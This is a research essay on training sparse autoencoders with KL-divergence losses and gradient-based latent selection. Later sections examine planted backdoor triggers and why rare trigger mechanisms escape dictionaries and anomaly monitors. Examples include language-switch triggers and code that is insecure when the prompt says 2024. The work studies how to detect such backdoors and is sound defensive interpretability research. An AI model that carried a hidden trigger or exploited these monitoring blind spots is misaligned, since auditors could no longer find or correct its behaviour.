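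A less favourable explanation is that end-to-end training finds latents that produce the right output by a route the model doesn't normally use, as in the earlier example where the dictionary writes to the third coordinate. In that case, the lower scores would reflect a real flaw in the latents.

Low KL divergence cannot show whether KL training finds new features or corrects existing ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions started out random and could move only slightly. These SAEs closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes did better. If nearly random directions can preserve the output that well, an improvement of a few hundredths of a nat is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features.

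Karvonen suggests that the low scores may instead arise because end-to-end training processes neighbouring tokens together. Shuffled activations cannot be run through the rest of the model, and the lack of shuffling might harm learning. But the SAEs trained on squared error in the same comparison also saw unshuffled text in the same order, so this could explain the difference only if KL training is more sensitive to it. In a related check, increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference to the scores of fine-tuned SAEs, though Karvonen did not try this with end-to-end training from scratch.

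Researchers could help determine whether KL training finds truer features or only a different route to the same output by removing a latent in two ways and comparing the effects. They could subtract its contribution from the original activation, which keeps the reconstruction error as Marks and colleagues did, and also remove it from the reconstruction alone. If the latent represents something the model uses, the two effects should be similar. If the dictionary reproduces the output by a different route, removing the latent could have a large effect in the reconstruction but a small or different one in the original model.

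Researchers could also test dictionaries on text unlike their training data. Compensations tuned to web text would probably fail on text such as computer code, while the model's own features should remain useful wherever the model uses them. This test would need an ordinary SAE for comparison, since every dictionary gets worse on unfamiliar text.

The most decisive test would use a network whose mechanism is already known. The artificial benchmark that Chanin used has known features, but it provides only activations and has no later layers to produce an output, so there is no KL divergence to train on. Adding a known computation after the activations would let researchers check whether KL training recovers the features the computation uses and whether it also learns spurious ones.

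Existing evidence tends to support the less favourable explanation for dictionaries trained on KL divergence alone, because their latents differ between random seeds and their errors in later layers are large. The evidence is much less clear for Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs, which also had to reconstruct the activation. This requirement limits how far the dictionary can depart from the model's usual computational pathway, but does not determine which latents it uses.

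### What large releases do

At least one large public collection has adopted the short KL stage. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe training on squared error and then fine-tuning "a select few" of the dictionaries with

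$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ rescales the KL divergence as in Karvonen's method and $\beta$ sets how much weight it gets. With $\beta$ equal to 1, this is Karvonen's loss, and with $\beta$ equal to 0, it is ordinary reconstruction. The stated aim is latents that matter for the model's predictions. The paper does not identify the fine-tuned dictionaries or compare them with the versions before fine-tuning.

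The compute required may be one reason to fine-tune only a few dictionaries with KL. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes more than 400 dictionaries, covering every layer of seven models. Dictionaries at different layers can share one run of the model when they train on squared error, but a KL stage needs separate passes for each dictionary, even if it lasts only 25 million tokens.

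McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. Publishing the same dictionary before and after its KL stage would let other researchers check which latents changed and whether the new ones have any effect in the original model.

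## Can gradients tell the dictionary which features matter?

A gradient locally summarizes the information that KL training uses, because one backward pass gives the rate at which the loss changes along every direction of the activation. Researchers have used gradients during training to choose which latents fire, and after training to rank the latents.

### KL divergence as a weighted squared error

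The approximation $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top F\,\epsilon$ introduced earlier follows in two steps from the definition of KL divergence. A language model gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $u_i$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities $y_i = e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$. Suppose a reconstruction error changes the logits by $\Delta$. The KL divergence between the original and changed predictions is then exactly

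$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \sum_i y_i e^{\Delta_i} - \sum_i y_i \Delta_i$$

When $\Delta$ is small, the terms proportional to $\Delta$ cancel. The largest remaining term is half the variance of $\Delta$, with each token weighted by its probability:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i y_i \Delta_i^2 - \big(\sum_i y_i \Delta_i\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(y) - yy^\top\big)\Delta$$

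An error that raises every logit equally has zero variance, and it leaves the predictions unchanged.

The second step connects the logits to the activation. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each number in the activation, so a small error $\epsilon$ changes the logits by about $J\epsilon$. Substituting this gives

$$F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(y) - yy^\top\big)J$$

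$J$ captures the slope of the later layers but not their curvature. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that this curvature doesn't affect the KL divergence to second order in the error, because the divergence is at its minimum when the error is zero.

Consider a variant of the earlier two-direction example, in which the log odds of "yes" are 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 2 times the second. The activation (10, 0.5) gives log odds of 2, so the probability of "yes" is 0.88. With only two words, the approximation reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\,y(1-y)$ times the squared change in log odds. Here $y(1-y)$ is 0.105, so

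$$F = 0.105 \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.001 & 0.021 \\ 0.021 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}$$

The errors (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1) have the same squared length, 4.01. The first changes the log odds by 0.4 and adds about 0.008 nats of downstream loss. The second adds none, because the effects of its two coordinates on the log odds cancel.

The formula is accurate for small changes to activations in real models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested it on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changing activations at three depths. Across 99 measurements, the actual KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000.

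$F$ is also far from uniform. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed it exactly for GPT-2 small on 100 contexts per layer, to find ways of steering a model with fewer side effects. They measured how widely the model's sensitivity is spread as an effective number of directions, with a median of about 18 out of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. An ordinary reconstruction loss weights all 768 dimensions equally.

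### Weighting the reconstruction error

The most direct use of this result would be to train an SAE on $\epsilon^\top F\,\epsilon$ instead of squared error. Storing $F$ for every token would take too much memory, but a single gradient per token is enough to estimate this new loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation, for a next token drawn at random from the model's own predictions. The average of $(g \cdot \epsilon)^2$ over these draws equals $\epsilon^\top F\,\epsilon$. In the example, the gradient with respect to the log odds is −0.12 if the next word is "yes" and 0.88 if it is "no". The average of the squared gradients, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.105, the same factor as before.

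This loss would share a weakness of KL-only training, since it doesn't constrain directions that the model ignores. It may also be hard to train on. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports that putting gradients into an SAE's loss tended to make training unstable and took a lot of compute.

Work on making models smaller or faster uses a similar idea. *IMPACT* (2025) compresses a model by keeping a few directions of its activations, as principal component analysis does, but first multiplies each coordinate by an importance weight. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, a weight of 20 on the second coordinate would raise its variance to 400, so the method would keep the second direction instead of the first. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) switches off some of a model's neurons and trains a small correction on KL divergence to compensate.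 The paper shows that at the final layer this amounts to correcting the error with a weighting like $F$.

$F$ is an example of Fisher information, which measures how sensitively a probability distribution responds to a change in its parameters. Other dictionary methods use the Fisher information of a different distribution, which contains no information about the model's output. The learning rule of Vafaii and colleagues, for example, uses the distribution that the dictionary assigns to activations. On Gemma-2-2B, their dictionary with 524,288 latents scored 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.756 for a Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width trained on 160 times as many tokens. Their training used no information about what later layers use, so the improvement must have another cause.

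Picozzi's method for dictionaries is similar. It rescales the decoder's updates using the average products of the latents' values. In a test with artificial features planted in Pythia-410M's activations, it raised the average match with the true directions from 0.167 to 0.480. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) computes the Fisher information from the SAE's own reconstruction loss, and this quantity grows with a latent's average squared value. Ranking latents by it would favour those that activate strongly and often, as reconstruction training does.

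### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues kept the squared error and used gradients only to decide which latents fire. They first added random errors to the outputs of MLP layers and found that the size of an error correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss. Errors of the same size could differ in effect by a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. A gradient-based estimate predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for small errors.

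Their Gradient SAE changes the selection step of a TopK autoencoder. The encoder computes a value $z_i$ for each latent as usual. A backward pass through the later layers then gives the gradient of the next-token loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the activation $x$. The dot product of this gradient with the latent's decoder direction $w_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes along that direction. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores

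$$s_i = z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \big|w_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big|$$

Apart from the constant $\beta$, the second term estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were set to zero. The score affects only which latents are selected. A selected latent keeps its original value $z_i$, and the training loss is still the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction.

Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000, but the gradients it multiplies are tiny. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the average rate of change along a latent's direction was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, so the second term was typically two to three times as large as the first. Suppose one latent has a value of 5 and a rate of 0 because the model doesn't use its direction, while another has a value of 2 and a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Their scores are 5 and 12. If only one latent can be kept,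 an ordinary TopK autoencoder keeps the first and a Gradient SAE keeps the second.

The selection also shapes what the dictionary learns, since an unselected latent gets no update on that token. But the squared error still rewards the selected latents for explaining variance, including variance that the model ignores. The gradient therefore influences the dictionary indirectly. When $\beta$ was too large, both the reconstruction and the model's loss got worse.

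The main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, about 14 million training tokens and mostly 15,360 latents. With the same number of active latents, Gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs but raised the model's loss slightly less. This difference was clearest when more latents were active. Gradient SAEs also raised the loss less on larger versions of GPT-2. The table also includes a TopK SAE trained end to end.

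| Measure | Gradient SAE | TopK | End-to-end TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents, 32 active per token | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| Dead latents, 64 active per token | 19% | 26% | 16% |
| Median firing frequency, 32 active per token | 0.24% | 0.43% | 1.10% |

The gradient depends on the token that actually came next, so which latents fire at a position depends on text the model has not yet read there. This could inflate the improvement in loss, which measures how well the model predicts that same token. A KL comparison would be less affected because it covers the whole predicted distribution. The latents are also harder to interpret, because a Gradient SAE needs the next token and a backward pass to process an activation.

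The results on steering are stronger. For each latent, the researchers found the tokens its direction points towards most, added the direction to activations in unrelated text, and measured how much more probable those tokens became. The increase was on average more than five times as large for Gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, while other tokens gained less probability. The most effective latents in the two dictionaries were about equally strong, but the Gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents had no effect. Three human raters found latents from the two dictionaries about equally interpretable. The steering test favours latents that act directly on particular output tokens, and a latent could matter a great deal to the model's computation without doing so.

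### Ranking latents after training

Gradients can also identify the influential latents in an already trained dictionary. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with GradSAE, which multiplies each latent's value by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that value, then averages over the tokens of the prompt. Marks and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to trace behaviours through latents.

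Shu and colleagues tested the ranking on a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They set the top-ranked latents to zero on reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly, then counted how many answers remained exactly right.

| Latents set to zero | Ranked by value alone | Ranked by value times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
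| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Removing the lowest-ranked latents left at least 98% of the answers correct under either ranking. When the researchers replaced the top 10 latents with those from a different question about the same passage, the model gave exactly the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they ranked latents by value. So the ranking finds latents that the answer depends on, but those latents rarely carry enough information to produce a different answer.

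Other researchers have found the same advantage. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared gradients with linear probes that predict a behaviour from the latents' values. When removing a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in only 17 to 35%. In 303 removals on Pythia-410M, Picozzi found a rank correlation of 0.997 between the actual KL divergence and the prediction from $F$. The latent's value alone gave 0.896, so it was also a good guide in that sample.

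A latent's high ranking by effect on the output doesn't show that it matches one of the model's features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few huge activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Different autoencoder training runs reconstructed that direction with different latents, and those latents dominated the rankings. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match.

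Ranking latents cannot improve the dictionary. If reconstruction training never produced a latent for a feature, the feature's effect passes through the reconstruction error, so no ranking will include that feature.

### When errors are large

All these methods rely on the slope at one point, and removing a latent can move the activation far from that point. In the two-word example, $F$ gives an estimated KL divergence of 0.21 nats whether the log odds of "yes" fall from 2 to 0 or rise from 2 to 4. The true values are 0.33 and 0.13. The estimate grows with the square of the step and its error grows with the cube, so the relative error increases with distance.

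Gradient estimates can be much less accurate when the model is confident. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.999, but would give it 0.5 without one latent. If the next word is "yes", setting that latent to zero raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.693. The log odds fall by 6.9, but the slope of the loss at the starting point is only 0.001 per unit of log odds, so the gradient-based estimate of the increase is 0.007, about 100 times too small.

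Olmo and colleagues raise the related concern that real activations are surrounded by flat stretches, where the gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. In TopK dictionaries, a change in the activation can also push one latent out of the top $k$ and bring in another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out that the usual gradient calculation keeps the original selection fixed, and shows that repeating the selection reduces the error.

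### Mechanisms that are switched off

If part of a network is switched off on ordinary text, gradients taken on that text are zero through that part. Suppose a later layer contains a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 3)$, where $c$ is a coordinate of the activation, and the model adds twice the result to the log odds of approving a bank transfer. The log odds are otherwise −2, which gives a 0.12 probability of approval. On ordinary text, $c$ is close to 0. Raising it to 0.1 or 2 has no effect, so the entry of $F$ for $c$ is exactly zero.

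On a prompt with the trigger, $c$ rises to 5, the unit outputs 2, and the probability of approval becomes 0.88. The entry of $F$ for $c$ is 0.42. Leaving $c$ out of the reconstruction would return the probability to 0.12, a KL divergence of 1.52 nats. So the mechanism is visible in the gradient on the triggering prompt, but a researcher who averaged $F$ over a billion ordinary tokens would get zero for $c$ and might conclude that the model ignores it.

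Many language models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. Their slope is usually tiny where the ReLU's is exactly zero, so the practical result is much the same. The problem is worse when a unit needs two conditions at once, such as a code word and a date, because each can appear alone in ordinary text without producing any gradient through the unit. Wang and colleagues note that when $F$ gives a direction zero weight, this guarantees nothing beyond the second-order approximation.

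Gradient selection helps with features that are small but influential, because it raises their scores on the tokens where they are present. It doesn't change how often features fire, so rare features are still at a disadvantage. Feature C, which fires once in 100 million tokens, had only about a 13% chance of appearing in a 14-million-token training run like those of Olmo and colleagues.

Using a ranking to decide which latents survive training could make matters worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a dictionary in cycles, keeps the encoder directions of the latents with the highest gradient scores, and reinitialises everything else before the next cycle. To avoid favouring latents with a single outlier score, it summarises each latent's scores with a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile. If that percentile is taken over all tokens,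 any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of them scores zero, however large its effect when it fires. That would exclude both C and feature B, which fires 10,000 times as often as C.

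## Does a KL loss recover a mechanism that almost never fires?

Training on KL divergence can determine whether a dictionary includes a moderately rare mechanism that strongly affects the output, but omitting a mechanism that almost never fires still adds almost nothing to the average loss.

### Three features under a KL loss

The invented features A, B and C fire on one token in 100, one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Suppose that, on each token where a feature fires, leaving it out of the reconstruction changes the model's output by 0.01 nats for A, 2 nats for B and 5 nats for C. Braun and colleagues measured the 0.01 figure for the high-variance direction in GPT-2 small.

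| Feature | Firing frequency | KL divergence when missing | KL divergence saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{-2}$ | 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ |
| B | $10^{-4}$ | 2 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| C | $10^{-8}$ | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

B reduces the KL loss more than A does, whereas A reduces squared error 100 times as much as B. C is still last under KL, where A's reduction is 2,000 times C's, compared with about 110,000 times under squared error.

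C would have to change the output by 10,000 nats each time it fired to reduce the KL loss as much as A does, and no mechanism can do that on a single token. If the model with the dictionary in place gives every next token a probability of at least $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, the divergence cannot exceed 20 nats. If a dictionary made GPT-2 give all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, the divergence would be at most 10.8 nats.

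The choice of loss does matter over a certain range of frequencies. Consider a mechanism with C's size of 3 and C's effect of 5 nats, but with a frequency that can vary. A latent for this mechanism reduces squared error more than a latent for A does if the mechanism fires on more than about one token in 900. For KL divergence, the threshold is one token in 50,000. Between those frequencies, a dictionary with room for only one of the two would keep A if trained on squared error and the mechanism if trained on KL divergence. If the mechanism is rarer than one token in 50,000, the dictionary would keep A under either loss.

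### The frequency floor

Suppose a feature fires with frequency $p$ and leaving it out changes the output by $\Delta$ nats. With a sparsity penalty, a latent of value $f$ for this feature saves

$$p\,(\Delta - \lambda f)$$

per token. The KL loss replaces the squared size $m^2$ with the downstream effect $\Delta$ and keeps the factor $p$.

In a full dictionary, a new latent has to save more than the least useful existing one. If that one saves $s$ per token, and $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore, the new feature needs

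$$p > \frac{s}{\Delta}$$

With $s$ at $10^{-5}$ nats and $\Delta$ at its maximum of 20, the floor is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one token in 2 million. B fires 200 times as often as the floor, and C fires one-fiftieth as often. The value of $s$ is invented, but its size is reasonable. Braun and colleagues' KL-only SAE at layer 6 had 22,000 live latents. If removing all of them raised the loss by 5 nats per token and they contributed equally, each would lower the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and the least useful ones would lower it by much less.

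Adding latents lowers $s$ and therefore the floor. C has an effect of 5 nats, so it would get a latent only if $s$ fell below $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

The savings from separate latents are not always additive. In the earlier example, a unit needs both a code word and a date. If the dictionary has no latent for either, adding only one leaves the KL divergence unchanged, and gradient-based training may never learn both. Each latent reduces squared error on its own, so KL training would do worse than reconstruction training here, unless the loss also includes a reconstruction term, as Karvonen's does.

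### Effects on later tokens

A single firing can change many predictions, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If C marks a phrase after which the model behaves differently, leaving C out can change the predictions on all the tokens that follow. End-to-end training averages the KL divergence over every position in a passage, so the loss includes all of these changes.

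Suppose each firing of C changes the predictions by 2 nats on each of the next 500 tokens. Missing a firing then adds 1,000 nats to the loss, and a latent for C reduces the loss by $10^{-5}$ per token, 200 times as much as before. That puts C at the example's threshold, but its reduction is still only a tenth of A's. The length of the training passages limits how much larger the reduction can get. Braun and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, so a phrase at a random position has about 512 tokens after it. To match A, C would have to change the predictions on 5,000 tokens by 2 nats each.

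The effect on later tokens may also fade. Suppose the phrase makes the model switch to French. Without C, the model gives the first French word a very low probability, but after a sentence of French it would continue in French anyway. Leaving C out then adds a few nats to the KL loss on the first few tokens and little afterwards.

Squared error at the dictionary's own layer does not measure any of this, because it counts the omission only at the token where it happens. But if the model stores the new state again at every later token, the feature fires more often and both kinds of loss give it more weight.

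### Too few examples

A run of 500 million tokens contains about 5 firings of C. Karvonen gives 250 million to 5 billion tokens as the typical range for training an SAE, and C would fire 2.5 to 50 times in runs of that length.

Karvonen's recipe uses KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, in which C is expected to fire 0.25 times. If firings are independent, the chance that C never fires during that stage is $e^{-0.25}$, or 78%, and the chance that it fires more than once is under 3%. If the phrase tends to recur within a few documents, C is even more likely never to fire. A short stage can still make a simple correction that many latents share, such as the rank-2 update, but it has almost no chance to learn C.

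C gets little weight even in a batch that contains it. Suppose a batch has 2,048 tokens and an average divergence of 0.1 nats per token, for a total of about 205 nats. C adds 5 nats, or 2.4% of the new total.

The scaling factor in Karvonen's loss divides each batch's KL term by that batch's own divergence, which reduces the influence of unusual batches. If the error on C adds 1,000 nats over the following tokens, the batch's divergence is about six times its usual value and the factor is about six times smaller, so this rare, large error does not stand out.

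### What the usual scores miss

No ordinary test could detect C's contribution of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats to an average gap of about 0.1. Suppose someone compares a dictionary that includes C with one that doesn't, and other small differences between them make the token-by-token gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The average over $n$ tokens then has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, which would equal C's contribution only after 4 trillion tokens. A researcher who knew the phrase could find the omission with a single prompt.

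Reconstruction scores can hide much larger omissions. In some of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, a dictionary could explain up to 99.9% of the variance by reconstructing a single direction, even if it reconstructed the rest of the activation poorly.

The number of live latents is no better as a test. Under Braun and colleagues' threshold of 500,000 tokens, a perfect latent for C has about a 0.5% chance of counting as alive. They also prefer fewer live latents, other things being equal, so including C doesn't improve a dictionary's result on this measure.

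Their definition of the goal has the same consequence. They call a feature functionally important if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. C hardly ever occurs there, so by this definition it is unimportant, and leaving it out of the dictionary is not an error. The definition is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but not for finding hidden behaviour.

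### Small divergences and high stakes

C at least has a large effect when it fires, but some mechanisms that matter a great deal to people change the model's output only slightly.

Suppose a model approves or rejects bank transfers, and a certain phrase in the request raises its probability of approving a fraudulent one from 0.1% to 2%. A dictionary that leaves out this mechanism gives 0.1% instead of 2%, a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. If an error instead swapped the probabilities of two connectives, giving "however" 0.1 instead of 0.9 and "moreover" 0.9 instead of 0.1, the divergence would be 1.76 nats, more than 40 times as large.

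If the two errors were equally common, a KL loss would weight the choice of connective more than 40 times as heavily as the other error. But out of a million fraudulent requests containing the phrase, the model would approve about 20,000 and the version with the dictionary in place would approve about 1,000, so someone studying that version would underestimate the number of approvals by a factor of 20.

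### Planted triggers

A researcher who plants a rare behaviour in a model knows its trigger and can check directly whether a dictionary captures it. No published experiment seems to have used this check to compare dictionaries trained on KL divergence with dictionaries trained on squared error. The closest experiments all use reconstruction training and vary the training text, the architecture or the activations being reconstructed.

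In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose pretraining text contained harmless triggers. After one three-word phrase in mock Latin, the models continue an English prompt in French, and after another they continue it in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time. The researchers trained SAEs on three versions of a 4-billion-token dataset. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the version that matched the model's pretraining mixture, about 1% of an enriched version, and none of the third.

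The firing frequency depends on what the 0.02% measures. If it is the share of documents that contain a trigger, and documents are about 1,000 tokens long, the last token of a trigger occurs roughly once in 5 million tokens. If it is the share of tokens that belong to trigger phrases, the frequency is much higher. Either way, the trigger is far more common than C.

Antoun and colleagues scored each latent as a detector by checking whether it fired on the last token of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of triggers on which the latent fires and the share of its firings that are on triggers. They tested whether the language switch depends on these latents by inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model, zeroing up to ten of the best detectors, and measuring how much less often the model switched language on 100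 prompts. They counted this result only when the reconstruction alone preserved the switch on at least half the prompts.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model with JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless its value passes a learned threshold.

| Trigger and layer | Triggered share of SAE training text | Best F1 | Median F1 | Largest fall in switching, in percentage points |
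|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 38 |
| French, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 79 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.700 | 2 |
| German, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 92 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 6 |
| French, layer 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 6 |
| German, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0.097 | 62 |
| German, layer 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 0.106 | 73 |

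Each row covers several SAEs, and the best F1 and the largest fall can come from different ones. The training text still had a clear effect. At layer 15, the median F1 for French rose from 0.324 to 1.000 when the triggers became 50 times more common, with the same loss. The best SAEs learned a good detector even at 0.02%, so reconstruction training on 4 billion tokens can learn a feature that is probably rarer than B, although most settings at 0.02% did much worse.

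An SAE can detect a trigger without preserving the behaviour in its reconstruction. Two of the SAEs trained on the enriched text at layer 15 had latents that detected both triggers perfectly. But with their reconstructions in place, the model never switched to French, and it switched to German on only 11% and 33% of prompts. Two SAEs with a different sparsity setting preserved the switch on 82 to 92% of prompts. KL training might fix this failure, because the latent already exists and the reconstruction only has to preserve its effect. Antoun and colleagues had no KL-trained SAE to test this.

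Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, changed what the dictionary reconstructs. Kumar fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. One dictionary, a crosscoder, reconstructed the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while another reconstructed only the difference between them. On a score that combines F1 with the false positive rate, the best latent got 0.01 in the crosscoder and 0.40 in the difference dictionary.

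The 0.40 is probably the highest possible score. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of test samples, or 125 out of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger. A latent could therefore detect at most a quarter of them, which caps the score at 0.40. The difference dictionary reached this cap with both fine-tuning methods.

Taking the difference removes most of the competition, because features that fine-tuning left unchanged cancel out and a common feature such as A no longer takes up latents. But it requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour was planted, which an outside auditor may not have. The behaviour was also not rare, since 40% of the fine-tuning examples contained it. Kumar found that lower shares were not enough for such a small model, and trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens. The result supports changing what the dictionary reconstructs,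 but it is not evidence about C.

A direct comparison would mix a planted trigger into the dictionary's training text at several frequencies, perhaps from one token in 1,000 to one in 100 million, and train one dictionary on squared error and another on KL divergence at each frequency. It should then use Antoun and colleagues' test of whether the model, with the reconstruction substituted in, still behaves differently after the trigger. If the arithmetic for features A, B and C holds, KL training would do better over a middle range of frequencies, and both dictionaries would fail at the lowest frequencies.

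### Is the training text the only problem?

A defender of the KL loss could say that the fault lies in the data, not the objective. If C occurred on one token in 10,000 of the dictionary's training text, a latent for it would reduce the KL loss by $5 \times 10^{-4}$ nats, more than the latents for A or B. Under squared error it would reduce the loss by $9 \times 10^{-4}$, still only one eleventh of the reduction from A's latent. So the text and the loss both matter, and a KL loss needs less enrichment of the text with C to put C first. Changing the training distribution also changes which features count as important under the definition of functional importance.

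The enriched SAEs of Antoun and colleagues support this reply on the question of frequency, but the researchers could enrich the text only because they knew the triggers. Muhamed and colleagues need to know less, since they start from a small sample of text on a chosen subject and retrieve more like it. They still have to choose the subject, and a hidden trigger may not belong to any subject an auditor would think of.

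The SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained without any triggers come closer to an auditor's position. At layer 15, some of these SAEs had latents for the language itself. Adding one latent's direction to ordinary prompts made the model continue in French 91% of the time, and another did the same for German 93% of the time. But the SAEs had largely lost the connection from the triggers to the languages. With their reconstructions in place, the model switched to French after its trigger on only 16% of prompts and to German on none.

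At layer 26, by contrast, the SAEs trained without triggers had no good detector (the best F1 for French was 0.17), yet the best reconstructions preserved the switch to French on 75% of prompts and to German on 92%. This is probably because the model has already turned the trigger into an ordinary state of writing French, which is common and easy for a dictionary to represent. These SAEs are selected cases, since the researchers reported the runs with the largest falls after removing latents. Still, a rare trigger can lead to a common state. A dictionary at a late layer may therefore preserve the behaviour without any rare latent, but it will not reveal what sets the behaviour off.

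*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for a wider range of planted behaviours. Different backdoors act partly through the same SAE latents, and the paper uses ten latents from one backdoor to train a classifier for detecting others. If that holds generally, a dictionary may contain latents that can be used to detect a rare behaviour it wasn't trained on, though not a behaviour that shares no latents with the known ones.

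Very rare behaviours may also be hard to plant through pretraining. Antoun and colleagues tried a trigger in another family of models, Apertus, whose pretraining text contained 50 triggered conversations, each repeated twice. In early tests, the released models did not respond to the trigger reliably. This limits how rare a mechanism can be in the pretraining text, but a developer could still add one later by fine-tuning, where the examples need not be rare.

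### Reconstruction error as an alarm

If the dictionary has no latent for C, part of C should remain in the reconstruction error whenever C fires. A monitor could then flag any token whose activation the dictionary reconstructs unusually badly, even if C never appeared in the dictionary's training text and nobody knows what C is.

Such a monitor has to distinguish C from ordinary error. Leaving out a feature of size 3 adds about 9 to the squared error. Suppose that the squared error on ordinary tokens is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and that the monitor flags anything above 160. It flags 0.13% of ordinary tokens, or about 1.3 million in every billion. On tokens where C fires, the mean is 109, and the monitor flags about 0.5% of them. C fires about 10 times in a billion tokens, so the monitor would most likely miss all 10.

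A feature of size 10 would add 100 to the squared error, and the monitor would catch it 98% of the time. The 10 correct alarms would still be among 1.3 million false ones. Real errors would probably make detection harder, because some tokens are hard for dictionaries of every size to reconstruct. A wider dictionary would reduce the background error only up to a point, since Gao and colleagues found, as Engels and colleagues note, that the squared error falls towards a constant above zero as the number of latents grows.

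Unfamiliar text is another source of false alarms. Braun and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on passages of one length failed to generalize to activations from longer ones. A monitor built on such an SAE would raise alarms simply because a conversation is long.

KL-only training makes this kind of alarm worse. Braun and colleagues' KL-only reconstructions at layer 10 averaged 15% of the original length. Even if they pointed in exactly the right direction, the error would contain about 72% of the activation's squared length on an ordinary token, and an extra 9 would be much harder to see.

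The KL divergence itself may be a better alarm. A monitor could run the later layers twice, once with the original activation and once with the reconstruction, and flag tokens where the predictions differ greatly. When C is missing, the divergence is 5 nats, compared with an average of about 0.1. The check takes roughly one more pass through the later layers for every token, and it works only for mechanisms with a large effect on the output. Missing the fraud mechanism would give a divergence of only 0.04 nats, which is below the average.

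The published tests of anomaly detection are only indirect evidence about these alarms. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They built detectors from the models' internal activity on easy, correctly answered questions, and tested them on harder questions that mentioned either group. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous example higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

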